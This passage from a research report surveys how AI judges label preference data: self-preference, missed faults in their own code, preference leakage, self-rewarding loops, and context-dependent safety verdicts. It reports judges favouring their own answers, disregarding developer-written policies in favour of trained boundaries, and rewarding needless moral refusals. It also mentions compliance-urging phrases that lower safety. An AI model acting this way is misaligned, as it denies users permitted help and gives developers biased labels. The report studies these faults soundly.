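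A judge can also agree with human raters because it shares their mistakes. Suppose all the raters wrongly favour the answer with a list in 15 percent of pairs. A perfect judge would agree with them on 85 percent of pairs and a judge that made the same mistakes would agree on 100 percent, so ranking judges by agreement would put the worse one first. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant describe a related problem. If most of the safe answers in a test contain apologies, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with the human labels but fail on data without apologies. In their tests, judges matched the human majority on 62 to 71 percent of pairs, and those with higher agreement were not reliably less sensitive to surface cues.

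Measured reliability also depends on which human judgments the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51 percent. Under the first measure, a match with any one expert counts as agreement, so the rate rises as the experts disagree more.

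## How well models judge their own answers

In many training pipelines, the judge assesses its own text or that of a closely related model. DeepSeek's policy model grades its own answers, and Claude ranks responses that can train later versions of Claude. Such a judge may miss a fault in its own answer, perhaps because it still has the misunderstanding that caused the fault. It may also favour its own text for reasons unrelated to quality, which researchers call self-preference. The best-controlled evidence suggests that missed faults account for more of the wrong verdicts, although self-preference has received most of the attention.

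### When choosing one's own answer is a mistake

Early studies counted how often a judge picked its own answer over another model's. This count is hard to interpret without knowing which answer was better. For example, a judge whose own answers are better on 80 of 100 questions would pick them 80 times if it judged perfectly.

| | Picks its own when it is better (80 pairs) | Picks its own when it is worse (20 pairs) | Picks its own overall |
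|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Judge Y | 65 | 15 | 80% |

Judges X and Y choose their own answers equally often, but X makes no mistakes and Y makes 30. They differ in harmful self-preference, the chance that a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. This chance is 0 percent for X and 75 percent for Y.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how well models judge their own answers on tasks with checkable answers. They had eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of the same seven other models, presenting each pair in both orders. The tasks were mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and code. Models that solved more of the problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. These models also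 chose their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when exactly one answer in a pair was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right about 97 percent of the times it chose its own.

But when Qwen's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86 percent of the time, and 73 percent of the time on the knowledge questions. Larger models generally did worse on this measure. The 97 and 86 percent figures are compatible because Qwen was seldom the one in error. They imply that the rival had the correct answer in only about one such pair in 25.

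Qwen's high average accuracy at judging its own mathematics is misleading, because its mistakes fall mainly on problems it can't solve, where a correct label would have improved it the most in training.

### Whether models recognise their own text

One explanation for self-preference is that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, using summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model was given one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person. In one version it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

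All three models also favoured their own summaries. The researchers could show that there was overrating without asking people which summaries were better. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5, judging the same pairs, gives its own 0.5. If the two models agreed, these probabilities would add up to 1. They add up to 1.2, so at least one model is overrating its own summaries.

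Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy passed 90 percent, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, showed the same relationship. That makes it less likely that something else about the training caused the link, but the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also swapped the labels on the summaries. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their name. On the other there was no clear effect, and Llama 2 showed none on either.

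A more recent paper, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the label from that of the text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 sentences, then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. No model had written the sentences, so there was no writing style to recognise, although a simple classifier could identify the right model from its choices half the time.

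Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, mostly because the selections were good and other judges scored them highly too. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. The remaining advantage was 0.003 points.

The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Claude Opus 4.7 marked up work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 marked down work labelled as someone else's. Labelling full research proposals as the judge's own also raised their overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but slightly lowered their feasibility score.

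A developer can avoid this bias by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt. That is easy when the judge is given two anonymous answers, as in Constitutional AI, and harder when a model reviews what it has just written. The experiment doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary text, where a model may still recognise its own style.

### Favouritism or a fault the judge cannot see

A judge that can't solve a problem will have trouble telling a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. It will sometimes pick its own wrong answer because it is guessing, and the measure of harmful self-preference will count this as favouritism.

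Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, check for this by replacing the judge's own losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. The rival's better answer stays the same. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's worse answer})$$

They reran four earlier studies in this way, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues. Over 37,448 comparisons, 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some of their results:

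| Judge | Test | Probability given to its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH500 | 40.8% | −1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The last row fits poorly with the claim that models favour text they recognise. On one of the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used, when GPT-5 judged a summary to be the worse of two, GPT-4 was much less likely to vote for it if GPT-4 had written it than if another model had.

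Some self-preference remains after the control, notably in the larger Qwen and Llama models on knowledge questions. Some individual results rest on small samples, such as the 20 questions for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500. The control may also remove too much. It matches answers by whether they won or lost, so if a judge favors its whole model family, some of that preference could end up in the baseline.

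A judge that errs equally for every model doesn't bias an evaluation ranking in its own favor. Its errors are a bigger problem for training data, because a preference pair is just as wrong when the judge errs from ignorance as when it favors its own answers. Gemma 2 9B shows no self-preference on MATH500 but still gives 40 percent of its vote to its own wrong answers.

In at least one case, a judge's errors do depend heavily on which model wrote the answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges check answers against criteria that a program could verify. For code, each criterion was a unit test, and the judge had to decide whether the code would pass it. For tests that the code failed, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly passed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own code by the rate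 for code from unrelated models.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It was also the most accurate judge in the study, right on 97 percent of tests, so it caught nearly every failure in other models' code but missed far more in its own. The ratio was 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B, which judged its own code slightly more strictly than other models' code.

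GPT-5's failures might be harder to spot because its code is better. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and in the easiest group GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures.

GPT-5 could miss its own bugs without recognising the code as its own. If it misreads a problem, it writes a program that fits the misreading, and it may misread the problem the same way when it checks the program. Another model's bug comes from a different mistake, which GPT-5 has a better chance of noticing. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from recognition, but either way the judge rarely catches a class of faults that it makes itself.

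The effect was much weaker on simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself four to five points out of 100 higher than its treatment of other models would predict. The size of that difference is less certain than the results on code because the reference was a majority vote of five other models.

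### Whether more capable models are fairer

Stronger models judge more accurately overall, but Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found no tendency for stronger ones to be more neutral about their own work.

The researchers compared answers that were about equally good, so that differences in quality wouldn't affect the results. All 20 models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, and their groupings agreed with this rule on about 80 percent of pairs.

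Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74 percent of pairs. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose a given answer both times in 43 percent of pairs. The difference, 0.31, is its self-preference score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer both times in 19 percent of pairs, compared with 42 percent for other models' answers, so its score is −0.23.

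Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its skill as a judge predicted its score. Among the 13 models that could reliably pick the better answer when the gap in quality was large, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three did neither. Releases of the same model can also differ. DeepSeek's March 2025 release of V3 was almost neutral, at 0.02, while the later V3.2 scored 0.23.

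Yang and colleagues intend the subtraction to remove general style preferences, but it can't do that. Their baseline treats each of the two answers in turn as the given one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and also writes them will still appear to favour itself, and Claude's negative score could reflect a preference for a style it doesn't write in. Whether a judge favours its own answers or just a style may not matter much for training data, since either kind of judge would push a policy toward a style for its own sake.

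Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored close to chance even on pairs with an obvious winner. The judges had to reply with a single letter, and the result is probably due more to that format than to a lack of ability.

Chen and colleagues found that larger models favoured their own wrong answers more than smaller models did, and the trend remained for several of the largest models under the control used by Roytburg and colleagues. These results give no reason to expect the strongest available judge to be neutral about its own answers. It may still be the best choice, because a model that is rarely wrong has few bad answers to favour.

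### Preference leakage

A judge can also overrate a model because that model was trained on data from the judge or from a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues named this effect preference leakage (*Preference Leakage*, 2025).

To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. The leakage score for two judges is the average of

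$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}$$

over the two students, where $W_{\text{own}}$ is the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher and $\bar{W}$ is the average of the win rates it gets from the two judges. If GPT-4o gives its student 60 percent of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40 percent, the average is 50 and the score is 20 percent.

The leakage score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Repeating the experiment with a larger student, Qwen2.5 14B, gave the same pattern. Both large effects involve Gemini, so the amount of leakage depends a good deal on which models are compared.

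For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the writer to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

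In all these cases the student imitated complete answers. When the student instead learned from the judge's preference labels through DPO, the score was only 5.2 percent. This setup is the closest to how this report uses the term "AI judge", and the result suggests that a student picks up less of a judge's preferences from its labels than from its written answers. But the result comes from only one pair of judges and one small student.

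The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, with accuracy ranging from 30 to 53 percent. A small classifier trained to sort the answers by teacher was 82 percent accurate, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style roughly halved the leakage between a GPT and a Gemini judge, from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The judges seem to respond to familiar features without identifying where they come from.

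Related models may favour one another even when neither is known to have been trained on the other's outputs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. In nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge tended to favour the related model.

Leakage can make training look more successful than it was. If a developer uses the same judge to label training data and to test the trained model, part of the measured improvement may come from the judge giving higher scores to outputs that its own labels shaped.

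### Attempts to remove self-preference

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to let the judge reason before its verdict, but the evidence for this has become weaker. Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning substantially reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length did best. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for difficult questions, they found the benefit inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more after reasoning. Reasoning may well help a judge find the right answer without making it more neutral when it doesn't find it.

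Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. In four models that strongly favored their own answers, this cut the bias by 31.5 percent on average. LongCat's bias fell by 70 percent, while that of the other three fell by less than 20 percent on average.

A more direct approach changes the judge's internal activity. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations on biased and unbiased verdicts and computed a vector that pointed from one to the other. Adding this vector while the model judged news summaries reversed 97 percent of its unjustified votes for its own answers, but also about 90 percent of the justified ones, so it mostly made the judge vote against its own answers whether they were good or bad. A second method of finding the vector reversed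 as many unjustified votes but still overturned 47 percent of the justified ones. Training the judge with DPO was more selective, correcting 49 percent of the unjustified votes and overturning 11 percent of the justified ones.

Li and colleagues tested several remedies for preference leakage on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs. Without any remedy, GPT-4's rate of wrongly favouring that answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Warning GPT-4 about the bias or paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce this gap, and reasoning reduced it only to 15.6 points. Adjusting the verdicts using a held-out set reduced it to 7.3. Panels of judges from different model families also reduce self-preference but don't remove it.

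### One model that writes, judges and learns

In a closed loop, a single model writes several answers, judges them, trains on its judgments and repeats the process. Both answers in each comparison come from the same model, so self-preference in the strict sense can't decide between them, and removing it would do little for the loop. Missed faults matter much more. If the model judges both its faulty code and its correct code to be correct, they get the same reward and it learns nothing from the difference. If it is confident in a mistaken solution, it will prefer answers that contain the mistake, and training will make them more common.

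The best-known example of a model judging its own answers to produce training data is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human-written examples of answering and judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair for DPO, then repeated the procedure with the improved model.

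The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of everyday instructions judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 15.4 to 20.4 percent over three versions. The model also became a slightly better judge without further human labels, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent. But its answers more than doubled in length, which may have helped its win rate. It also improved little on mathematics and logic, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models judge worst on the tasks they perform worst on. Training on its own judgments seems to have helped the model use what it already knew better, but it had no source of corrections for what it didn't know.

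The researchers stopped after the third version, so their results don't show where the gains would have ended. In a successor paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues argue that such loops level off quickly because they train the model to answer but not to judge. They added a step in which the model compares its own judgments and learns from the better ones, and they controlled for answer length. Over four rounds, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent.

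As that loop improved the answers, more of them scored close to the maximum of five, and the judge increasingly gave both answers the same score. Two answers with the same score can't form a preference pair, even if one is still better.

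## Requests whose right answer depends on context

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how much zolpidem, a common sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. The assistant could give an amount and warn against mixing the drug with alcohol, or it could leave out the amount, ask whether the person is safe, and give a crisis line number. Which response is better depends on the context the judge has about the request.

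| What the judge knows | Better answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Arguably the dose | Most people probably ask out of caution or curiosity, but some don't |
| The assistant is a reference tool for hospital staff | The dose | A nurse may need it to treat an overdose |
| The user has just written that they can't go on | The crisis line | The amount could help them harm themselves |

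The correct label varies across the rows even though the answers are the same. The question comes from *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts a general user with one who has depression.

To label such a pair, a judge has to understand the case and then apply its policy to that case. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, write this as

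$$f(x \mid s) = g(h(x), s)$$

where $x$ is the request and $s$ is the policy. The function $h$ turns the request into a description, such as "self-harm information, high severity", and $g$ gives the verdict that the policy prescribes for that description. A judge that overlooks the user's distress fails at $h$. A judge that knows the hospital's policy allows dose information and still prefers the crisis line fails at $g$. More information about the request can repair a misunderstanding, but it won't make a judge follow a policy that it disregards.

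### Adding information about the request

Alloula and colleagues tested understanding and policy-following separately on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models built for safety checks. The task was safety classification, in which a judge reads one request, sometimes with an answer, and labels it safe or unsafe. The judges never compared two answers, so the results aren't error rates for preference data.

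To test understanding, the researchers kept the policy fixed and added notes explaining new terms. They used 194 English requests that use slang or mention events from after July 2024, close to the end of many judges' training data. In one request, the user mentions their enthusiasm for "LeBron" and a neighbour's child who wants to earn pocket money. The request seems to be about basketball until the note explains that people use the player's name as a euphemism for masturbation.

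The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged requests that are really unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe requests that the judge flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Of the 194 requests, 61 are unsafe. A judge that flags 50 requests as unsafe, 33 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.59. A judge that calls every request safe scores zero on both F1 and kappa.

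The notes raised F1 by 0.06 on average. For the judge in the example, that would mean about three more correct flags among the same 50. GPT-OSS-20b gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the notes. On a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which depend on local knowledge, notes did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words, and unrelated notes barely affected their scores.

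### Changing the policy

Judges did much worse when the policy changed. The original policy covers five categories, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and mostly allows neutral information about them. Leaving this policy out of the prompt changed average accuracy by at most 0.02. Either the judges were ignoring the policy or it matched what they had learned in training.

The researchers wrote two altered policies to test whether judges would change their verdicts to follow them. One treats all content about self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other treats any mention of a listed category as unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On the multilingual requests, judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts, but they changed about 5 percent on average.

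Judges can follow an arbitrary policy that has nothing to do with safety. Most judges correctly classified over 95 percent of texts about sport and other harmless subjects under a policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe. The researchers then applied this policy to the multilingual requests, which all count as safe under it, however hateful or violent they are. Most judges still followed the policy, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, misclassified 15 to 45 percent of the requests.

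Another experiment removed the idea of safety from the task by replacing the labels "unsafe" and "safe" with "class 1" and "class 2" while keeping the content of each policy. Judges then responded to the altered policies more than twice as strongly. New labels shouldn't have helped if the judges had failed to understand the policy or the requests. The more likely cause is that the words "safe" and "unsafe" call up a boundary the judges learned in safety training, and that boundary outweighs the written policy.

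However, a judge can change more verdicts without getting more of them right. The table shows accuracy on the multilingual set, averaged over the two classes so that guessing scores 50 percent.

| Policy and material | Safe or unsafe | Class 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, requests only | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm allowed and sexual content barred, requests only | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention barred, requests only | 54.1% | 55.9% |
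| Any mention barred, requests with answers | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Across this set, the set with new terms, and a public benchmark, renaming raised accuracy in eight of ten tests with an altered policy, but lowered it by 19 points in one. Clearer wording may explain some of the gain, because the class version spells out which content belongs in each class for every topic, whereas the safety version describes levels of severity. The two versions scored about the same under the original policy, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since judges could rely on their training there.

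GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted most to a new policy, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among those that adapted least. Adaptability wasn't reliably related to accuracy, so a developer can't infer it from a benchmark score. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

### From single requests to preference pairs

Misclassifying a request reverses the preference label mainly when one answer complies and the other refuses. A judge that wrongly considers the zolpidem question dangerous will prefer an answer that gives a crisis line to one that states the dose. If both answers state a dose, the judge can still pick the more accurate one.

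When an AI judge labels preferences, it reads the request alongside the answers, which can affect how it understands the request. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B described each request's topic, its framing (such as research or fiction), and whether it asked for instructions. It did this once with each candidate answer in view. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same request differently depending on the answer. The model then described each request once without an answer, and fixed rules turned the descriptions into labels. Of the 465 pairs that still got a label, 65 had their label reversed.

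Using a single description makes the labels consistent, but the description may still be wrong. On a test set of 200 requests, the model detected a demand for step-by-step instructions in 43 cases where human raters mostly saw none, and it never made the opposite mistake. Under the researchers' rules, this error can cause a helpful answer on a sensitive topic to be labeled harmful and a needless refusal to be labeled justified. For eight of the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, the model declined or offered support instead of producing a description, as if it were talking to the person who wrote the request.

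Context can also be a document that the answer should rely on. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on supplied texts. The judge receives instructions to check first whether a refusal to answer is justified and, between two real answers, to prefer the one that the text supports, then the more complete one, then the more concise one. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right answer regardless of which is shown first, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best of 20 judges, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, scored 55.3 percent.

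o1 was right in only one order in another 13 percent of pairs, and wrong in both orders in nearly 32 percent. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, would not correct most of its errors.

Judges often failed to choose a refusal when it was the right answer. When the document contained the answer, o1 correctly rejected the refusal in 96 percent of pairs. When the document didn't contain it and the other response was invented, o1 correctly chose the refusal in only 48 percent. For Skywork-70B, a specialised judge, the figures were 82 and 11 percent. Xu and colleagues also tried telling judges which criterion decided each pair. This helped most with justified refusals and concise answers, but the overall gain was small.

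Judges often reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when a verdict also had to rest on the right criterion to count as correct. All of these judges date from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably score higher.

### When the right answer depends on the user

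The zolpidem question comes from U-SafeBench, In and colleagues' benchmark of 1,507 requests that would be risky to fulfil for a particular user. The users' profiles include depression, pregnancy and a criminal record for arson. Each model saw the profile and the request, and passed if it refused. On average, 18 models refused 18.6 percent of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 63.8 percent. Three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, scored between 4 and 6 percent.

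The average understates how well models handle conversations. Many of the requests are commands to an AI agent, such as an order for beer, and models refused only 10 percent of those, compared with 43 percent of the questions. The benchmark also treats refusal as the only safe response. It counts helping someone with depression buy margarita ingredients as a failure, though many people would find a refusal patronising. Apart from Llama Guard, these models were answering requests rather than judging answers.

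Some models did better when they first wrote down what to avoid with the user and only then answered. The average for 15 models rose from 21.3 to 28.0 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 83.5 percent and also became slightly more helpful to users whose profiles gave no cause for concern.

A user's profile can strongly affect a judge's scores when the judge is told to assess the answer for that person. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most vulnerable users, the same advice scored about 5 out of 7 without the profile and 3 with it. The researchers didn't compare the scores with expert ratings, so the drop doesn't show whether o3 used the profile correctly.

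This result is compatible with the judges' resistance to altered policies. A profile adds facts about the case, and models have already learned that the same advice is riskier for someone who is ill or in debt. To follow an altered policy, a judge has to set aside part of what it learned.

When judges produce preference data, however, they often see only the conversation. Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users' own words could replace a profile by adding up to five personal details to each request. They tried the details that users said they were most likely to mention and those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set closed the gap between the scores with and without a profile.

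When the request leaves out such details, there may be no correct label. Ai2's *Contextualized Evaluations* argues that an evaluator who doesn't know the user's background or purpose can't settle which answer is best, and may judge by style or formatting instead. For the zolpidem question without context, a soft label near 0.5 would be more accurate than a confident choice. A third answer, such as one that gives general safety information and mentions where to get help, might also be better than both of the others.

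### Judges that reward needless refusal

AI judges favour refusals on moral grounds more than users do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' votes on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with verdicts from GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or legality, from technical ones, which cite limitations such as a lack of current data.

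| Outcome for the refusal | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical: won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical: lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Ethical: tied | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Technical: won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical: lost | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Technical: tied | 39% | 14% | 9% |

The judges declared fewer ties than users did, which explains part of the difference. If GPT-4o had turned users' ties into equal numbers of wins and losses, ethical refusals would have won about 19 percent of the time. They won 31 percent, and the gap of about 12 points suggests a real preference for refusal. The gap for Llama is about 6 points. Neither judge shows a gap on technical refusals.

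Users' votes are a poor reference for harmful requests, though. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave 480 participants an innocent or a malicious motive for each request, and they preferred full compliance in both cases. Pasch's data don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so they can't show how many of the refusals were needless.

Lyu and Rahmani tested this more directly by training a policy. They labelled 443 pairs twice, once with Llama 3.3 70B as an ordinary judge and once with their fixed rules, and the labels differed on 93 pairs. They then trained copies of Gemma 4 12B on each set of labels and tested them on 1,319 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Copies trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6 percent, about the same as the untrained model's 45.2 percent, while copies trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5 percent. Both groups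 refused about 85 percent of toxic requests. Training on the judge's labels therefore did not reduce needless refusals, but training on rule-based labels for the same answers did. However, the test covers only one policy model, and the researchers used their own method to help choose the pairs, which may favour that method.

Whether AI judges overvalue or undervalue a refusal seems to depend on the reason it gives. The judges in Pasch's study overvalued refusals that cite harm, while those tested on ContextualJudgeBench undervalued refusals that cite a lack of information. Training on labels with both biases would push a policy to moralise too readily and to admit ignorance too rarely.

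Preference models can also undervalue replies that fall between refusal and compliance. Zheng and colleagues tested replies that give general information but no details the user could act on. These replies cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but the six preference models in the study scored them too low to encourage them. A low score may sometimes be reasonable, because these replies were by definition deliberately vague and contained no explicit refusal, which could conflict with a constitution that emphasizes honesty.

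Developers can discourage needless refusal by giving the judge an easier question. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 mini grades responses to harmless prompts from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (a reply that shuts down the conversation). The final reward averages this judge's reward with the score from a preference model that favours helpful answers. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a refusal was justified, because the developers have already classed the prompt as harmless. This approach doesn't work for the zolpidem question, because no one can class it as harmless without knowing who is asking.

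### When a judge should resist context

A judge that always believed the context would be easy to fool. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, and some prompts include text meant only to override a model's caution. When In and colleagues added short phrases urging models to comply, the average safety score on U-SafeBench fell from 21.3 percent to 13.5 or 8.9 percent, depending on the phrase. Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge would also be more vulnerable to incorrect information. A fixed boundary offers some protection.

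Even true information can distort a judge's verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues told judges how their verdicts would affect the future operation of the model being evaluated. This changed how the judges assessed the same responses, although the information had no bearing on whether a response was safe.

A judge should require stronger evidence for a claim when wrongly believing it could do more harm. Including a crisis line does little harm if a user falsely claims to be in distress, but stating the dose could contribute to a death if a user in distress falsely claims to be a nurse. A judge should therefore need stronger evidence to relax its standards than to tighten them. A hospital's description of its tool is better evidence than a stranger's remark in a chat, because the hospital controls who can use the tool.

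This argument doesn't justify the resistance that Alloula and colleagues measured. They put their altered policies in the judge's instructions, which the developer writes, so a judge that disregards those instructions isn't protecting anyone from a lying user. It is applying the boundary it learned in training instead. When a company revises its constitution and has an earlier model label data under the new text, the labels may follow the old rules that model was trained on where they conflict with the new ones.

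## Ethically subtle requests and the wording of the constitution

A judge that follows its constitution can still struggle to reach a verdict, because two of its principles may support opposite answers. More context doesn't help much in these cases. Even with all the relevant information about the user, the judge has to decide which principle matters more, and constitutions often leave that decision open.

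*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case. A user asks an assistant to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, to make it more relatable to friends on social media. The assistant declines, explains that the account deserves to keep its original form, and suggests sharing it unchanged.

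The researchers asked models whether this reply complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it did, because the Spec compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's own interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it didn't, because the Spec also lets the assistant transform text the user supplies, even if it is sensitive.

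Each judge relied on a real provision of the constitution. Claude's reading arguably fits the text better, because Gemini's provision concerns the user's interests and the assistant's objection was about the dignity of the account. But someone who expects the user to regret the post could reasonably side with Gemini. If the judges disagreed in the same way over a preference pair made up of the refusal and the rewritten account, the label would depend on which company's model was the judge.

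### Three judges applying one specification

To find many such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had models write requests that force a choice between the two. They also had each request rewritten to lean toward one value or the other, which brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

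Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged answers that five OpenAI models had given to some of these requests. Each judge received the full Model Spec, reasoned about possible violations, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini 36.5 percent. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5 percent of the answers and with Gemini on 72.4 percent, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8 percent.

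The researchers summarise this as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but it works for more than two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

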